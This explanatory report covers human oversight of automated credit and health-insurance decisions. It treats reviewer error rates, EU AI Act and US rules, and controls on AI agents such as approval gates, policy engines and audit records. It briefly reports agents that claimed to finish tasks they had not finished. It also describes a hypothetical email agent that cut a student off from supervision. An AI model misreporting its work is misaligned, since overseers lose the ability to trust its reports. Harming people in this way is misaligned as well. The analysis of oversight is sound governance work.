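| 30% | 300 | 100 | 70 | 270 |
| 12% | 120 | 40 | 88 | 168 |
| 3% | 30 | 10 | 97 | 117 |

Review reduces mistakes only if *e* is greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. Here that threshold is about 23%. If the system improves until its error rate is below the threshold, a reviewer with the same *c* and *f* will introduce more mistakes than they correct.

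In practice, reviewers who saw that the system was usually right would probably override it less often. They would then spoil fewer right answers but also catch fewer mistakes. A reviewer who never overrode the system would add expense without making its decisions better or worse.

The table also counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for health insurance. A physician who reviews only refusals can add only one kind of mistake, approving care the patient did not need. If a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a wrong approval, the review in the last row is barely worthwhile, because the ten wrong refusals it prevents count for 100 and the 97 wrong approvals it adds count for 97. This is a good argument for the American rule that software may approve care but not refuse it, and a weaker argument for having people check every decision.

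### Green's case against oversight policies

Before most of these laws existed, Ben Green (2021), then at the University of Michigan, argued that human oversight can do harm even when the reviewer makes no difference to the decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they relied on people for oversight that research suggested they could not provide reliably. He also argued that these policies made faulty systems look acceptable, since a government could adopt a dubious algorithm and point to the person checking it, and that they let the agency and the vendor blame that person when something went wrong.

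Green wanted to replace this with oversight of the institution. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

Research since then mostly supports his doubts about reliability but does not show that review is useless. Chanda's doctors caught a third of the AI's mistakes, and a minority of the bail judges were very good. His point about legitimacy is harder to test, but the lawsuit over Cigna's batch refusals shows how it might happen, because the company's defence relies partly on a physician having approved each refusal.

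The AI Act partly answers Green's objection, because it treats human oversight as a way to address risks that remain after its other requirements are met. But none of the laws described above clearly requires a bank or an insurer to show, before using a system, that its own reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it would be easier to meet now than in 2021 because researchers have developed ways to run such tests.

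### Reasons for review apart from accuracy

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it made decisions slightly less accurate, partly because a person, unlike software, can be held accountable. This works only if the person had a real chance to change the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A clerk with ten seconds per file does not meet that condition, and holding her accountable mostly protects her employer.

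Another reason for human review is dignity. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic evaluation dehumanising, and the argument that justice sometimes requires ethical judgment about an individual's circumstances. The dignity argument is more persuasive for a decision about custody or disability care than for a car loan, where many applicants would probably prefer an accurate answer to a personal one. And if a reviewer adds mistakes, some people will be wrongly refused for the sake of everyone's dignity.

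Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is a better reason for human review. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight focuses too much on whether the official exercises good judgment, and should also examine whether the person affected can understand, question and help reshape the decision.

The experiments above are also a poor guide to how well this kind of review works. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same information about each applicant, so the professionals had little to add. A borrower who contests a refusal, however, can bring a payslip showing that the software misread €3,200 as €320. The reviewer can correct that error without being better than the model at assessing applicants. The low rates at which reviewers catch mistakes are therefore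 much weaker evidence against the rights to reconsideration in EU and Colorado law than against routine sign-off.

Review may also catch failures that are concentrated in one group and don't show up in an average error rate. Suppose a credit model makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 applications, as in the last row of the table, but all 30 are among 60 applicants who are paid in cash. Reviewing all 1,000 applications would leave 117 mistakes. Reviewing only those 60, with the same rates of correcting and adding mistakes, would correct ten and add three, leaving 23. The lender would first have to compare many files to discover that the model's mistakes were among applicants paid in cash.

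### Designs that help

One way researchers have tried to improve review is to have the reviewer commit to a judgment before seeing the system's output. Accuracy rose when Chanda and colleagues did this, but they did not compare it with showing the AI's answer first. Everett's trial tested both orders, and both did better than conventional resources. The evidence that the order itself matters is therefore weaker than the method's popularity suggests.

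Committing first has a practical advantage, though, because it leaves a record. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) used seven clinical studies in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The records let researchers see how each doctor had relied on the AI. If an insurance regulator had the physician's first judgment, the AI's suggestion and the final decision for every refusal, it could assess the physician's independence much better than it could from a signature and a time.

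*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial of a warning that varied with the case. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

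That is probably the best evidence for any of these designs, although the improvement could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. A signal for each case seems more useful than a general warning, because it shows the reviewer which cases to check. But if all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green for a wrong answer and might mislead doctors as the apparently supportive sources did in Chanda's study.

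Planted errors are a standard way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but there is less evidence that they teach reviewers to catch more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases known to be wrong in reviewers' training and making sure that nobody's career suffers for overriding the system. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice, so a course alone is not enough. Planting a few errors in daily work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed would at least give them the feedback that the bankers in the European study said they lacked.

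Employers could also choose reviewers by their results. If only one judge in ten improves on the algorithm, it makes sense to find that judge and give her the difficult cases. Results are easier to measure in lending than in insurance, because a lender eventually learns whether the loans its officers approved against the model's advice were repaid, while an insurer may never know whether the care it refused would have helped.

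The last approach is to have software handle clear cases and people handle uncertain ones. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the finding was exploratory and other features of the experiments might explain it. The German research institute HIIG concludes that human judgment in lending matters most in ambiguous cases. Article 14 leaves room for this division of work, but the Medicare and California rules allow it only for approvals.

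Sending only uncertain cases to people depends on the system correctly identifying which cases are uncertain. If an applicant's income is recorded as €320, a scoring model will predict with high confidence that she cannot afford a car, so her file would never reach the loan officer. The lender would also need to send the officer a random sample of high-confidence refusals, and still reconsider any refusal that an applicant contests.

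## How do organisations fit AI agents to these duties?

An organisation can meet most of these duties if it decides in advance which of an AI agent's steps need human review and makes the agent wait for that review. This is harder than overseeing a model that produces one score, because an agent takes many small actions in each case, some of them irreversible.

The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's ordinary rules apply to AI agents, but it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

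### Why agents are harder to oversee

Suppose a lender's agent takes 20 actions on each car-loan application, such as opening a payslip, querying a credit bureau and running the scoring model. At 1,000 applications a day, loan officers who spent 30 seconds approving each of the 20,000 actions would need about 167 hours a day, mostly for harmless steps. They could review only the finished decisions, but a mistake in an earlier step may then be hard to find. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of applications will contain at least one error.

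Stopping the agent does not always undo what it has done. A request for a credit report may leave an inquiry on the applicant's record, and an applicant who is wrongly refused may give up the car before anyone corrects the mistake.

There may also be no single moment of decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's email. The agent declines low-priority meetings one at a time until it has cut a student off from supervision. Each refusal might look reasonable, and the leader would see the harm only by looking at the refusals together.

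*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) depend on a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. Overseers must be able to understand the system's behaviour in real time, and someone must be able to halt or reverse its actions. But agents may act too fast for people to follow, particularly when several work together. An emergency stop with set triggers works only if someone has anticipated the right ones. Rolling back an agent's work requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

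The paper's opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to make deliveries in person. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Someone who had overseen it only in Anthropic's offices would have had little warning of these failures.

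The criticism is strongest for agents with broad goals and many tools. It is weaker for a lender's agent that can take only a few actions, because the lender can require approval before each irreversible one. A person can also use a stop button without having predicted every reason to press it.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that Article 26 does not require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading seems too narrow, since deployers must follow the instructions for use and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the measures. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more convincingly that the Act does not make model developers disclose enough detail for companies that build agents on their models to meet their duty to help overseers understand the agents' limits.

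### Matching the check to the action

Organisations can make oversight manageable by checking risky actions more closely than safe ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes three levels of control. Under this scheme, an agent can read low-risk data with narrow permissions while the system keeps a log. Medium-risk operations must pass a check on the server. Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and other high-consequence actions need fresh approval from the person whose authority the agent is using.

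A consent screen at the start is not enough under this reading of Article 14, because a person must be able to step in while the agent is working. The paper also criticises prompts that read only "allow this action?", since the person cannot see what authority they are giving the agent. For example, a loan officer asked to approve "send letter 4,817" would also need to see that the letter refuses a loan, and which figures led to the refusal, to make a real decision.

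Nannini and colleagues use the term "automation boundary" for the division between what an agent does alone and what needs confirmation. They expect the technical standards to let deployers adjust it. They also want oversight to vary by case, with closer oversight for an applicant whose credit score is near the cut-off. This would direct attention to cases where a small error could change the result, but it would miss the borrower with the misread payslip, whose score would be far below the cut-off.

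Checks are easier to keep if they do not hold up other work. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the agent continue with any work that does not depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, while an officer examines a doubtful payslip, the agent could value the car but not score the applicant.

They also argue that the limits must be enforced outside the model. The model might not follow an instruction such as "never refuse anyone without approval". It is safer to withhold the model's technical permission to send a refusal until the lender's system has recorded an officer's approval.

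Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority adopted a test for agents in February 2026. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine processing untrusted input with accessing sensitive data and taking action that affects individuals. The lender's agent would fail this test if it worked without oversight, because it reads documents that applicants upload, handles their financial records and refuses loans.

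### Rules for a whole sequence of actions

An action can be harmless on its own but harmful after another one. An insurer's agent may need to read a patient's medical record and to email her employer about the company's plan, but it should not email the employer anything it learned from the record.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a separate "policy engine" that checks each action before the agent takes it, in light of everything the agent has already done. Each rule produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break that rule. For *n* rules, the engine combines these numbers into a single score:

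*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the risks are independent, *v* is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it.

A lender's rule could require the agent to compare an applicant's stated income with her bank deposits before refusing her. If the agent tried to send a refusal without making the comparison, *p* for that rule would be 1. The combined score would also be 1, regardless of the other rules, and the engine could block the refusal.

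Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be yes-or-no rules like this one. Rules that produce intermediate numbers are harder to manage. If ten rules each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.40, so the engine might stop an action that no single rule treats as risky. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge that nobody yet has enough data to check whether such scores match real violation rates. Their paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a tool of this kind.

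Their view of human approval is useful even without the formula. They treat approval as one step in the sequence, so someone still has to decide when the agent should ask for it and what the reviewer should see. They write that sending every action to a person "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

### Approving the plan in advance

Baum and Laux suggested that people might have to control agents mainly by setting limits beforehand, an idea they develop with two co-authors in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it sets the rules and values it must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises those instructions.

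A lender's credit manager might let the agent ask twice for missing documents, require it to pass conflicting income figures to an officer, and forbid it to infer anything about an applicant's health from their spending. Each week, the manager could read a sample of complete cases and look for problems the rules don't cover.

Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14(4). Inspecting whole cases helps people understand and monitor the agent, and expressing its instructions as reasons helps them interpret what it does. Revisable instructions and automatic hand-offs support people's powers to override and stop it. Baum and colleagues want advance planning to complement live intervention, since the plan also specifies when a person must step in.

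One objection is that the paperwork could create an illusion of control. A lender might keep detailed instructions and regular inspection reports without anyone acting on them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk and answer, in part, that the person in charge must account for any harm within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. But this is a moral duty to explain, and it would not give a refused borrower compensation or a new decision.

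Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out cases where the supervisor is an institution, including most uses by banks and insurers. At a bank, one department might write the instructions and another inspect the results, and neither might feel able to suspend the agent.

It is also unclear whether a bank that writes its own instructions for the agent could "substantially modify" it and so take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The Act's definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. A provider could reduce this uncertainty by specifying and testing the settings it expects banks to change.

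Approving a plan in advance cannot satisfy every duty. A physician who approves an insurer's criteria in January has not reviewed the request that a patient's surgeon sends in March. The Medicare and California rules require a clinician to consider that patient before the insurer refuses the request.

Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations that cannot meet the conditions for this kind of oversight should defer high-risk uses of agents. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. These positions are demanding, but a bank that cannot work out why its agent's behaviour has changed would struggle to show that anyone oversees it effectively.

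### Records that can support a legal finding

If a borrower complains about a refusal, an authority may need to find out whether a person could have stopped it. The authority cannot determine this from a log that records only when the agent sent the refusal.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* proposes a test for such records. To answer a yes-or-no legal question, a record must identify the legal category of each event and the relationship between the events that the question depends on. Here, it would have to identify the letter as a refusal of credit and the officer as someone with authority to stop it, and show that she had time to do so before the agent sent it.

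The record needs different links to answer other questions. To establish whether the agent had authority to obtain a credit report, the record must show whether the agent's permission covered that report and was still valid at the time. Establishing whether medical information reached an employer requires a record of each step from the information's source to the message.

The paper presents its test as a minimum, because a record can have all these features and still be false. It also describes an experiment in which three expert panels would answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but reports no results. The basic argument does not depend on the experiment, since nobody can recover a fact from a record that does not contain it, but the experiment could show whether experts can use the richer records.

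An organisation should not rely on an agent's own account of its work, much as a lender should not rely on a language model's stated reasons. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that the state of the system showed were incomplete. A lender should therefore take the time of a refusal from its mail system and the score from its scoring model, rather than from the agent.

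### Mapping the duties in six steps

Nannini and colleagues consider a full inventory of an agent's external actions to be the provider's basic compliance task, because the legal duties depend on what the agent does and whom it affects. The organisation that uses the agent can apply the same idea:

1. List every action the agent can take, including rare ones, with the data and systems it uses and the people it affects.
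2. Mark the actions that decide a person's outcome or materially shape it. Reading a payslip counts if the figure feeds a credit score. The Commission's draft guidelines also assess linked systems as a whole, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes.
3. Attach each legal duty to the action that triggers it.
4. Choose a reviewer for each marked action, and decide whether she must approve it first or can intervene while it runs.
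5. Decide what the record must show if someone later challenges the outcome.
6. Test the stop while cases are in progress, and check what happens to the unfinished ones.

The table applies these steps to two agents. A lender with customers in Germany and Colorado uses the first to gather data, score applicants, prepare refusals and write the notices. A California health insurer uses the second, which may approve requests but must pass possible denials to a physician. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply and that Colorado can enforce its new law.

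| Action | Duties | Reviewer and gate | Record | Stop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender: gather payslips, bank records and a credit report | AI Act oversight in Germany, because the data feed the score; in the US, naming the credit bureau | Agent works alone, but a loan officer resolves conflicting income figures | Each figure and the document it came from | Cut off the credit bureau; the application should wait for the missing data |
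| Lender: score the applicant | AI Act oversight in Germany | Agent works alone while a separate team monitors refusal rates | Inputs, model version, score and cut-off | Halt scoring; staff should receive new applications |
| Lender: refuse | Rights to human intervention or review in Germany; review on request in Colorado | Loan officer decides before the refusal takes effect; a colleague handles any later review | What the officer saw, what she decided and when she could intervene | Halt a batch; no refusal should go out by default |
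| Lender: write and send the notice | Principal reasons and credit-report disclosures in the US; Colorado's account of the technology's role | Employee compares the reasons with the scoring calculation before sending | The letter and the calculation | Halt sending; staff should still meet the legal deadline |
| Insurer: compare the request with clinical criteria | Software must use the patient's own records | Agent works alone, but a nurse obtains missing records | Records read and version of the criteria | Halt midway; staff should see what the agent has read |
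| Insurer: approve in full | No clinician required | Agent works alone; clinicians check a sample afterwards | The criteria the patient met | Halt approvals; staff should take over within the deadline |
| Insurer: pass on a possible denial, delay or change | Licensed clinician must decide | Physician records a view before seeing the agent's suggestion | First view, suggestion and final decision | Attempt a test denial from the agent's account; the system should reject it |
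| Insurer: write the denial notice | Name and telephone number of the responsible professional | Physician confirms the reasons | The notice and her confirmation | Halt sending; the physician should be able to change her decision |

Some of these checks go beyond what the law requires. For example, US federal credit law does not require the loan officer to make the decision, but if she does so before a refusal takes effect, she can catch some mistakes before the applicant loses the car. If she is genuinely involved, the German borrower may have to base any request for a later review on the Consumer Credit Directive instead of the GDPR.

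The separate team provides the layered oversight that Baum and Laux recommend.

The insurer has to define "approve in full" strictly, so that partial approvals go to a physician. It should remove the agent's technical ability to deny a request or approve less than the surgeon requested.

### How many physicians the insurer needs

Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 requests a day. Its agent approves 700 and sends 300 to physicians, who spend ten minutes on each. That is 50 hours of review a day. A physician who reviews for six hours a day can handle 36 requests, so the insurer needs nine physicians on duty, plus cover for holidays and illness.

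If it has only four reviewers, they can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each file or let a queue build up. At ten minutes per file, they would finish 144 files a day and leave 156, so 780 patients would be waiting after five working days. A new request would then wait more than five working days, longer than California allows for an ordinary decision.

At the disputed average of 1.2 seconds per file in the Cigna case, one physician could finish all 300 files in six minutes, which shows how strong the incentive for a token review can be.

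The insurer could better reduce the workload by collecting missing records before a file reaches a physician, approving more borderline requests or no longer requiring authorization for treatments it rarely refuses. Before shortening reviews, it should test whether physicians still catch planted errors in the shorter time.

The insurer also needs enough staff to take over when someone stops the agent. If staff take three minutes to approve each of the other 700 requests, the work will take another 35 staff hours a day. Without that extra capacity, stopping the agent would delay care, and managers might hesitate to do it.

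### What AI companies require of their customers

Model suppliers have their own rules on human review, and some are stricter than US law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, insurance and medical matters.

A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* refers to high-stakes "decisions" instead of "actions". The new version covers decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The broader wording suits agents better because it makes it harder for a lender to argue that a harmful step was not the final decision. OpenAI also tells users of its ChatGPT agent not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

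Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation, and must hold a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI contributed to the decision. These requirements cover approving or refusing loans, producing credit scores used in those decisions, and deciding insurance claims and prior authorization.

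The policy waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, where the law permits it. An insurer's agent can pay a claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered, but it cannot approve only part of the care or attach conditions without review. This exception resembles the American state insurance laws. Loan approvals are not among the exceptions, so a person must review those too.

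A lender's contract with an AI company could therefore require human review even though federal credit law does not. However, Anthropic excludes cases where the model applies a fixed formula and exercises no judgment about the individual. If Claude only copied income figures into a scorecard and reported the result, the lender would probably not need a reviewer under this policy. The exclusion is reasonable for the formula itself, but without a reviewer, nobody might notice that Claude had copied a figure incorrectly.

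OpenAI's policy does not list similar exceptions. Read literally, it might require the insurer to review all 1,000 requests, since an approval also affects access to care. The policy does not define human review, so a brief check of each approval might be enough. OpenAI can also make exceptions for particular partners.

Anthropic has broadened its high-risk requirements since August 2025, when it limited them to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation, but it still excludes internal research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. Such summaries can influence a reviewer, so the exclusion may leave out some work that affects the outcome.

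These policies protect applicants less than a law would. Both companies can cut off customers who break their rules, and Anthropic says it monitors for violations. But an AI company may be unable to tell whether a loan officer read a file, because the officer would probably read it on the lender's system. The policies also give a refused applicant no way to demand a review from the lender.

### What is known about practice

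Usage policies are good evidence of what AI companies ask for, but they do not show how many banks and insurers comply. Surveys may not reveal compliance either. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for using agents, but a manager could sincerely give that answer even if the company's loan officers approved refusals without reading them.

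The 2025 AI Agent Index examined what developers disclose about 30 agent products. According to Nannini and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some developers may do more testing than they publish, but a bank choosing an agent may still have little independent evidence about it.

Vendors' descriptions need similar care. Kaptein and colleagues write that Kyvvu's tool checks an agent's steps before they happen and works with agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio. This helps explain the product's design, but the paper gives no results from customers, so it does not show that the tool prevents wrongful refusals.

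It is also unclear who does the reviewing. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that companies often give the job to an existing employee, and that some former employees return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. This is plausible, and experienced staff might make good reviewers, but the article is an opinion column and gives no figures on how common either arrangement is.

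The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth have produced much more detailed evidence about insurers, although they concern older software rather than AI agents. Colorado will require disclosures and audit logs from insurers starting in January, and these should provide better evidence. Inspectors could compare them with the number of physicians on duty.
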